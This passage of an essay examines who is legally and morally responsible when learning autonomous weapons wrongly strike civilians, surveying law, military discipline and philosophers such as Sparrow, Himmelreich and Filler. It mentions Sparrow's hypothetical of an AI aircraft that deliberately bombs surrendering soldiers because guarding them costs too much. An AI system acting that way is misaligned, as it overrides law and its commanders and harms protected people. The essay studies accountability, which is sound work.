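Whether a commander is reckless in using a weapon depends heavily on the alternatives. Suppose the weapon hits a wrong target in 2 per cent of attacks. Choosing it may be careful if a human crew would do so in 5 per cent, but looks reckless if another missile would do so in 0.2 per cent and the commander had time to fetch it. The duty of precaution involves a similar comparison but doesn't require proof of a guilty mind. The error rate is therefore most useful for judging whether the commander met that duty, though no individual faces an international criminal charge for breaching it.

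### The rest of the human chain

Command responsibility still applies as usual between people. Suppose a captain repeatedly releases the weapon near a village without checking for civilians, and a colonel knows but does nothing. In a court that accepts recklessness, the captain may be guilty of attacking civilians, and the colonel may then be guilty of failing to prevent or punish the captain's crimes. At the ICC, recklessness probably isn't enough to convict the captain, in which case the colonel wouldn't be liable either, because a superior's liability depends on the subordinate's.

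Spadaro argues that the first malfunction puts both officers on notice, and that the colonel may have to order the weapon out of use until someone has fixed it. This is sound advice, but notice alone doesn't make the captain's next release a crime at the ICC. The captain would have to be virtually certain that the weapon would malfunction again, and one malfunction shows only that it could.

Ford suggests that planners and commanders could arguably be co-perpetrators, people who commit a crime together under a common plan, if they agree to use a weapon they know can't reliably tell civilians from fighters in the environment where they plan to use it. Anyone who knowingly helps another person use the weapon for a crime could be liable for assisting that crime.

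Programmers are harder to hold criminally responsible. A war crime has to be connected with an armed conflict, and engineers often finish their work before the conflict begins. Ford cites Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, who found no international war crimes trial that had convicted someone for acts before a conflict started. Even an engineer who deliberately built a weapon to kill civilians might raise this defence. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat an outside programmer as a commander only in very exceptional circumstances, such as when the programmer controls how the weapon operates and the officer relies on that programming without question. They would not treat manufacturers or the officials who approve a weapon as commanders.

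Human Rights Watch adds that, in practice, the operator and the programmers can each blame the other, because both have in effect given the weapon instructions. It also found that victims would struggle to sue in the United States. The armed forces are immune from claims over wartime combat, and contractors are generally immune if they followed the government's specifications and didn't deliberately mislead it.

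Human Rights Watch concludes that nobody would be held responsible for most unlawful acts by these weapons, but that conclusion depends partly on its definitions. The organization excludes any weapon whose operator can effectively review and veto each attack, which leaves out the cases in which a commander is easiest to convict. It also concentrates on whether a commander could stop a weapon in flight, although the duty to prevent crimes begins before launch. Its main legal point still holds for a commander who releases a weapon in good faith and is then surprised by what it does. International criminal law offers little basis for convicting that commander, which isn't necessarily a flaw in the law.

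### Discipline, removal and state responsibility

An armed force can punish its own officers without proving a war crime. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty. A commander who never read the weapon's test report could be guilty of that even if no international court would convict. The offence is the neglect, not the deaths, and the sentence may be the kind an officer would receive for losing expensive equipment. The officer's own service also decides whether to prosecute.

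Removal from command requires even less. US Navy regulations describe a captain's responsibility for the ship as "absolute", and the Navy can remove a captain simply because superiors have lost confidence in them. After the *John S. McCain*'s collision in 2017, the Navy removed the captain, and it had already removed the admiral in charge of the fleet after a series of accidents. An army could apply the same practice to commanders who use learning weapons. They would then have a strong reason to ask questions before a launch, since an unexpected failure could end their careers.

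Removal is a decision about who should hold a post, so it can be reasonable even when the officer did nothing blameworthy. For the same reason, it doesn't establish that anyone wronged the people in the ambulance. The officer may keep their rank and pension, and the families may never hear the reasons. Removal also tends to affect only people in the chain of command, as the *McCain* case suggests, and not the designers of a bad system.

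State responsibility avoids most of the problems with intent. According to the ICRC's casebook, the traditional view is that states commit violations of the law of war, so measures to stop them are directed at states. Human Rights Watch has doubts about individual liability, but thinks it would be relatively easy to assign responsibility for an autonomous weapon's unlawful acts to the state that used it. A member of that state's armed forces released the weapon, and the families wouldn't need to show which officer or engineer made the mistake. They would still need to show that the attack was unlawful, since an honest and careful mistake may not be.

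The state might then have to stop using the weapon, use it differently, or pay compensation. But the families often can't bring the claim themselves, so their own government may have to, and it needs a court or commission with authority over the other state. If the claim succeeds, that state's taxpayers pay any compensation, and the commander who ignored a warning may face no penalty.

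## Is it fair to blame the commander?

A state can compensate the families of the people in the ambulance without anyone deciding whether the commander did wrong. Lawmakers can change who pays and who goes to prison, but not whether the commander deserves blame. On the usual account of moral responsibility, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew, or should have known, the facts that mattered. A driver whose brakes suddenly fail has lost control of the car. A nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle controls the syringe but doesn't know what is in it. We normally excuse both, unless the driver had skipped the last brake service or the nurse had noticed that the bottle looked odd.

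### Machines that learn on the job

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applied these conditions to machines that learn. An ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by specifying what the machine will do. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns the house down with a normal candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

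A learning machine upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each crossing was, and uses both to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover based its decision on pictures it took after landing. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for what they do, so society must either stop using them, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

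Part of this argument applies only to weapons that keep learning in the field. Matthias says errors are unavoidable in reinforcement learning because the system learns by trial and error while in use. A frozen weapon made its trial errors in a simulator before release. But Matthias also points out that nobody can inspect a neural network to see what it has or hasn't learned. This is also true of a frozen weapon, so its commander may know how often it fails without knowing which vehicle it will mistake for a launcher.

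Matthias adds in a footnote that a manufacturer who didn't warn customers of the dangers might still be responsible for selling the machine. Most replies that defend blaming commanders, like this one, focus on an earlier human decision rather than the machine's mistake.

### Sparrow's argument against using the weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into a case against fighting with such weapons at all. In his example, an aircraft run by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. It hasn't misidentified them. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument goes as follows:

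1. People can fight a war justly only if they can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, especially civilian deaths.
2. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander isn't responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because orders then influence its actions without determining them.
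4. The machine isn't responsible, because it can't suffer, and so nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for the deaths it causes, and using it in war is unethical.

The first step rests mainly on respect for the dead. Sparrow thinks that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. But he accepts that some deaths in any war are accidents with no culprit, so a weapon fails his test only if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties it causes. A weapon would pass if most of its wrongful attacks could be traced to careless people.

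Sparrow makes an even larger concession at the third step, comparing the use of a merely unpredictable weapon to firing long-range artillery. The officer who orders a barrage knows that some shells will land off target and is responsible for where they fall. A frozen weapon that mistakes an ambulance for a launcher seems to belong in this category. The third step applies only to a weapon that acts on something like its own beliefs and values and could have chosen otherwise. Sparrow admits that the meaning of this "could" remains "somewhat mysterious".

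Sparrow tries to clarify responsibility for autonomous weapons by comparing them to child soldiers. The main problem with using child soldiers is that they make real choices, which the commander doesn't control, but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Unpredictability matters less, since a child assassin may be more reliable than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to make real choices too, without being fully responsible for them.

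The comparison with child soldiers shows that something can make choices without being responsible for them, but not that the commander escapes responsibility. An officer who sends children to kill seems more blameworthy because the children can't be held responsible for what they do. Some of that blame is for the wrong done to the children, which has no parallel when the weapon is a machine. But some is for giving life-and-death decisions to someone unfit to make them, and that could also apply to a commander who releases a learning weapon.

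### Control over a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) also attacks the third step, but accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control. He says a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not happen in those situations without that order. This definition is demanding because an order that happened to work once is not enough.

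By this definition, the commander controls whether a weapon that might attack something is over the valley, but not whether it attacks a particular launcher. On a slightly different morning, it might have attacked another one, or none. Himmelreich concludes that the commander is responsible for taking the risk of an attack, but not for the particular bombing.

Himmelreich describes a killer who has two captives and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but that is no excuse. The comparison helps, but the killer's machine is certain to kill someone, whereas the commander's weapon will probably hit no civilians on a given mission. The killer is more like an official who approves 200 attacks by a weapon with a 2 per cent error rate. That official controls whether there will be a wrongful attack almost as fully as the killer controls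 whether there will be a death, while each commander who orders one attack controls only a small risk. So on Himmelreich's account, much of the responsibility may lie above the commander.

Other philosophers would hold the commander responsible for the bombing itself. According to what Himmelreich calls tracing theories, people can be responsible for something they no longer control if it results from an earlier choice they did control. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian, but could have chosen not to drive. Similarly, a commander who can't recall a weapon could have kept it on the ground. But drunk driving is wrong even when nobody gets hurt, and releasing a well-tested weapon may not be wrong in itself.

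Himmelreich mostly uses "responsible" to mean answerable, in the sense that others are entitled to demand that the commander explain the decision and perhaps apologise. In his example, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The head must explain the decision but is to blame only if it was negligent or reckless.

Such an explanation would give relatives some of what Sparrow says they are owed. They would learn who took the risk and why, but not why the weapon attacked this ambulance, which the commander may not know either. But the control condition is now very easy to meet. A commander who takes a one-in-ten chance of a wrongful attack controls whether the weapon flies, and so does one who takes a one-in-a-million chance. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an outcome can be before a commander stops being responsible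 for risking it. He shows that a commander can't escape all responsibility by saying "I didn't choose the target", but whether the commander deserves blame still depends on the size of the risk, the reasons for taking it and what the commander knew.

### Spreading responsibility along the chain

Other people besides the commander also took risks. Marcus Schulzke argues that responsibility is shared along the chain of command. He also points out that programming limits what a weapon can learn, and Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) use this point in *Lethal Military Robots* to argue that designers are still responsible when a weapon learns. The designers can be responsible for making those limits too wide, but they have much less control over what the weapon learns within them.

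Royakkers and Olsthoorn agree that responsibility normally stays with the commander, even for learning weapons, because someone still plans the operation and decides to use them. But they make an exception for some malfunctions. In October 2007, a malfunctioning robotic gun in South Africa fired about 500 high-explosive rounds and killed nine soldiers. Unless someone had reported a fault, an officer could have done little to prevent such an accident. In these cases, Royakkers and Olsthoorn would hold the developers legally liable, because developers know the technology best and can best prevent harm.

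Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, argues that when many people share responsibility, there is no fixed amount to divide among them. If two people push a man off a bridge, each is guilty of the whole killing. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, whom Oimann quotes, think that when many people each contribute a little, each is accountable to a small degree.

Both views seem right, but about different cases. People who knowingly commit a serious wrong together can each bear full blame for it. But suppose a programmer used a few blurred training pictures, a tester skipped the foggiest day and an officer read only the summary of the test report, and together these lapses led the weapon to destroy an ambulance and kill four people. Each of the three committed a small fault, but the faults together don't make any one of them to blame for the deaths.

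Oimann adds that one kind of responsibility can't replace another. A manufacturer's responsibility for making a safe weapon doesn't replace the soldier's responsibility for using it. Finding that an engineer was careless would therefore not show that the commander did nothing wrong.

### Acting together

The philosopher Seumas Miller offers a more exact account of shared responsibility. People act jointly when each does their part believing that together they will achieve an end they share. Each is then individually responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the result. In Miller's example, a soldier sees a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study video from a drone, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. If the man was in fact mending a pipe, they would all share responsibility for his death. But Miller distinguishes responsibility from blameworthiness,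 so an analyst who misread a clear picture might deserve blame even if the operator who relied on that reading didn't.

This works well for a team whose members know about the strike, but it is harder to include an engineer who trained a vehicle classifier five years earlier and never heard of the valley. Miller would still hold designers and manufacturers partly responsible if they knew that the weapon could behave unpredictably and cause great harm. Politicians and commanders who knew or should have known this and used the weapon anyway would be responsible for the resulting unjust harm.

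Miller also proposes closing responsibility gaps by redesigning people's jobs. An army could appoint an officer to compare every software update with the previous version, and to ground the weapon if it got worse at recognising ambulances. If an update went unchecked, that officer would be responsible, whereas previously no particular person would have been. This would be a good remedy for the three small lapses, because someone would have to consider their combined effect. But it wouldn't give us someone to blame if the officer did the job well and the weapon still failed.

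*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems (2022)* proposes that institutions distribute different kinds of accountability among the parties involved. In its example, a drone clears a room ahead of soldiers and shoots someone before any human can follow its reasoning. The article argues that holding the commander fully responsible would be unfair. Instead, the company that designed the drone might compensate the victims, the commander might lose career prospects, and other people might face criminal charges.

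The article uses a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls to decide how to distribute responsibility fairly. People choose the rules without knowing which position they will hold. Someone who might turn out to be either a company executive or a young lieutenant wouldn't agree to put all the responsibility on the lieutenant. But they should also consider that they might be in the room when the drone enters. They would then probably want compensation that didn't depend on proving anyone's fault, and might care about the lieutenant's career only if the penalty made another shooting less likely.

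The article ends with an example of responsibility far from the battlefield. Its author had seen computer simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics, and that indirectly influence doctrine and purchasing. The simulations contained no civilians. If an army relied partly on such a simulation to choose a weapon, and the weapon then handled civilians badly, it would be odd to blame only the commander.

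### Agreeing to take the blame

Champagne and Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, in what they call a "blank check". In their view, officers gain prestige from high rank and can give up some freedom in return. Royakkers and Olsthoorn quote Champagne and Tonkens's conclusion that nobody should deploy the weapon unless someone is willing to accept responsibility for it.

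Volunteering to take responsibility answers Sparrow's worry that punishing the commander would be unfair to the commander, because an officer who volunteered has much less reason to complain. But agreeing to be punished doesn't make the officer blameworthy. If a mother could agree to serve her son's prison sentence for robbery, she still wouldn't have robbed anyone. Likewise, an officer who signed after studying every test, and whose weapon then failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, would have done nothing wrong, even though the victims' families could name that officer as the person responsible.

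The signature could still matter morally, because it creates a duty to check the weapon before accepting responsibility for it. An officer who signed without reading the test results would deserve blame for that. The prospect of prison would also give officers a reason to demand more tests. But if signing led to promotion and failures were rare, the arrangement might attract ambitious officers who worried too little about the risk. An army could avoid this by attaching the duty to a post instead of asking for volunteers, but that would weaken the consent that made the punishment seem fair.

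### The soldier's share

Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that armies already know how to assign this kind of blame. Soldiers kill on behalf of a political community, so they have always shared moral responsibility with the people who direct them. The commander remains responsible when a weapon takes over the soldier's task.

Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American private who served in Iraq. Green and other soldiers left their post to rape and murder a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi. Green also killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. He had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and on a form he had listed "killing Iraqis" as his only interest. A court sentenced him to life in prison. Schieman argues that Green's superiors were also to blame for leaving him on duty, and that they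 might have been negligent even if he had never killed the family.

Schieman compares Green's inability or refusal to distinguish civilians from fighters with the moral limitations of a machine. Green's superiors had plenty of warnings, and a commander who left a weapon in service after similar ones would deserve blame for the same reason they do. But Sparrow's difficult case is a commander who had no warning. Schieman answers the charge of unfairness with "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden. That comes close to accepting Sparrow's conclusion that we could hold the commander responsible only by treating the commander unfairly.

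Schieman argues, more convincingly, that commanders choose how much to entrust to a weapon. The US Navy's Captor, a mine that launched a torpedo when it detected a submarine, had no judgement to trust, so commanders had to manage the risk by choosing where and when to lay it. More capable weapons are harder to manage because they may seem to understand more than they do. Schieman compares them to teenagers, who can seem mature before they are and who have only some adult freedoms under the law. A commander should likewise allow a weapon to do less than it appears capable of. If a commander knows this and still lets the weapon act freely near a village, it is fair to blame the commander for that decision.

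### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault. According to Oimann, they compare weapons to bridges. Engineers must design a bridge to withstand specified conditions, and drivers must respect its weight limit. If it collapses because the engineers ignored ordinary changes in temperature, or because a driver exceeded the limit, someone is responsible. But if it collapses in a once-a-century storm, and society had decided that building for such a storm would cost too much, then perhaps nobody is responsible.

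A weapon would likewise have a tolerance level, such as one wrongful attack in a thousand missions in clear weather. The manufacturer would have to account for delivering a weapon that makes ten such attacks in that many missions, and a commander would have to account for using the weapon in thick smoke. If both respect the standard and the weapon still destroys an ambulance, the deaths may be an accident for which nobody is to blame.

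The comparison is imperfect because the people who decide how strong a bridge should be usually belong to the society that uses it and pays for it. The people in the ambulance had no say in the weapon's tolerance level and may gain nothing from its use. Officials could set a very lenient level and then call every death an accident. Some responsibility therefore moves to whoever chose the level, and they should have to defend that choice to people outside the army that benefits from it.

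Simpson and Müller partly agree with Sparrow, who also accepts that some deaths in war have no culprit. They differ over how common such deaths would be with autonomous weapons. Suppose investigators examined 100 wrongful attacks and traced 90 to a skipped test, an ignored warning or use in the wrong conditions. The weapon would seem to meet Sparrow's requirement, since it would typically be possible to hold someone responsible. If they could trace only 10, it wouldn't. They might be unable to trace any attacks by a drone that destroys itself and sends back no video.

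### Using a weapon that nobody understands

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) argues that institutions create a responsibility gap through deliberate or negligent choices, and that artificial intelligence doesn't create one by itself. The law of war requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons. Filler says that if nobody can reliably understand how a system will behave in a given setting, using it there is already wrong, and the people who authorised it are to blame. On this view, commanders have no right to delegate killing to a system unless they can explain when and why it is reliable.

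Buchan and Tsagourias make a similar argument about the law. Filler gives the example of software trained in cities to recognise hostile behaviour. In the countryside, the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian activity. The software works as it did in the city, and the fault lies with whoever relied on its certification without considering the new setting.

The standard for how much a commander must understand can be read in two ways. It could require knowing how the network reaches each decision, but hardly any learned weapon could meet that requirement. It could instead require only reliable test results from similar conditions, which a well-tested weapon would have, though the commander may still face a failure that nobody foresaw. The second reading is more practical and fits Filler's emphasis on knowing a system's limits and failure modes, but it allows for a few deaths that are nobody's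 fault.

Filler also thinks that refusing to use the technology can be wrong. A commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process when a more precise and carefully limited, but less proven, system is available accepts harm that might have been avoidable. Following a long tradition in political ethics, Filler argues that even a justified decision to kill leaves a "moral remainder", meaning that the commander should feel the weight of the deaths but is not necessarily guilty of a wrong. This seems to describe the careful commander better than either "to blame" or "not responsible".

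Filler's greatest fear is that confidence scores and approval screens will work as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that software authorised a death when they chose it. This concern has some psychological support. Royakkers and Olsthoorn cite Detert and colleagues (2008), who argued that people are more likely to go along with unethical decisions when they believe they have little personal control. If that applies to soldiers, telling commanders that they aren't responsible for what their weapons do could make them more careless. This risk is a reason to keep holding commanders to account, but it doesn't show that any particular commander deserves blame.

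### Two commanders, two ambulances

The theories are easiest to compare when the harm is the same. Suppose one commander releases a frozen weapon in the kind of valley where testers flew it, after it has completed 2,995 clean test missions. An unusual combination of low sun, a wet roof and a bent aerial, which nobody had reason to test, makes the classifier label an ambulance as a launcher, and four people die.

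A second commander has a weapon of the same model, but its software changed a week ago. A technician warns that the new version has twice labelled ambulances as launchers in recorded footage. The commander is in a hurry and launches anyway. This weapon also destroys an ambulance and kills four people.

| | Careful commander | Commander who ignored the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Not responsible, because nobody could have predicted the failure | Responsible for launching, because the warning supplied the missing knowledge |
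| Sparrow | Responsible if the weapon is like artillery, but not if it really chose its target | Responsible at least for ignoring the warning |
| Himmelreich | Answerable for the risk, but probably not to blame | Answerable and to blame |
| Schulzke | Shares responsibility with the designers and the chain of command | Still shares it, but contributed more |
| Champagne and Tonkens | Whoever signed in advance takes the blame | The same person takes the same blame |
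| Schieman | Responsible, with blame depending on how well the commander judged the weapon | To blame, like Green's superiors |
| Simpson and Müller | Possibly nobody is to blame | To blame for using a weapon that may no longer meet the standard |
| Miller | Jointly responsible, but not necessarily to blame | Jointly responsible and to blame |
| Filler | Bears a moral burden, but is probably not at fault | At fault for authorising the launch |

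These are inferences from general arguments, since none of the authors discusses this pair of cases. The theories disagree about whether the careful commander is to blame, but under almost all of them the one who ignored the warning is. The exception is the blank check, which assigns blame before anyone knows how carefully the commander will act. That is a serious flaw in a theory of blame, though an army might still want the signature for other reasons.

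Himmelreich's verdict on the careful commander seems the fairest. The commander owes the families an explanation and should help investigators find the cause, but would not deserve punishment. Other officers would also learn from such a punishment that taking care makes no difference to whether they are punished.

Suppose a third commander ignores the same warning, but no ambulance is in the valley. This commander took the same risk for the same bad reason and deserves the same blame for taking it, even though nobody died. If an ambulance is present in only one such launch in twenty, an army that disciplines commanders only when someone dies will overlook the other nineteen.

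The second commander would also look much more like the first if the technician's warning had never arrived. Suppose a staff officer read it, thought it unimportant and filed it away. The commander would then have known that the weapon's software had changed but had no other reason to doubt it, and much of the blame would move to the staff officer. Senior officers could even keep their commanders blameless by keeping bad news from them. Whoever decides which warnings to pass on should therefore have to answer for the ones they hold back.
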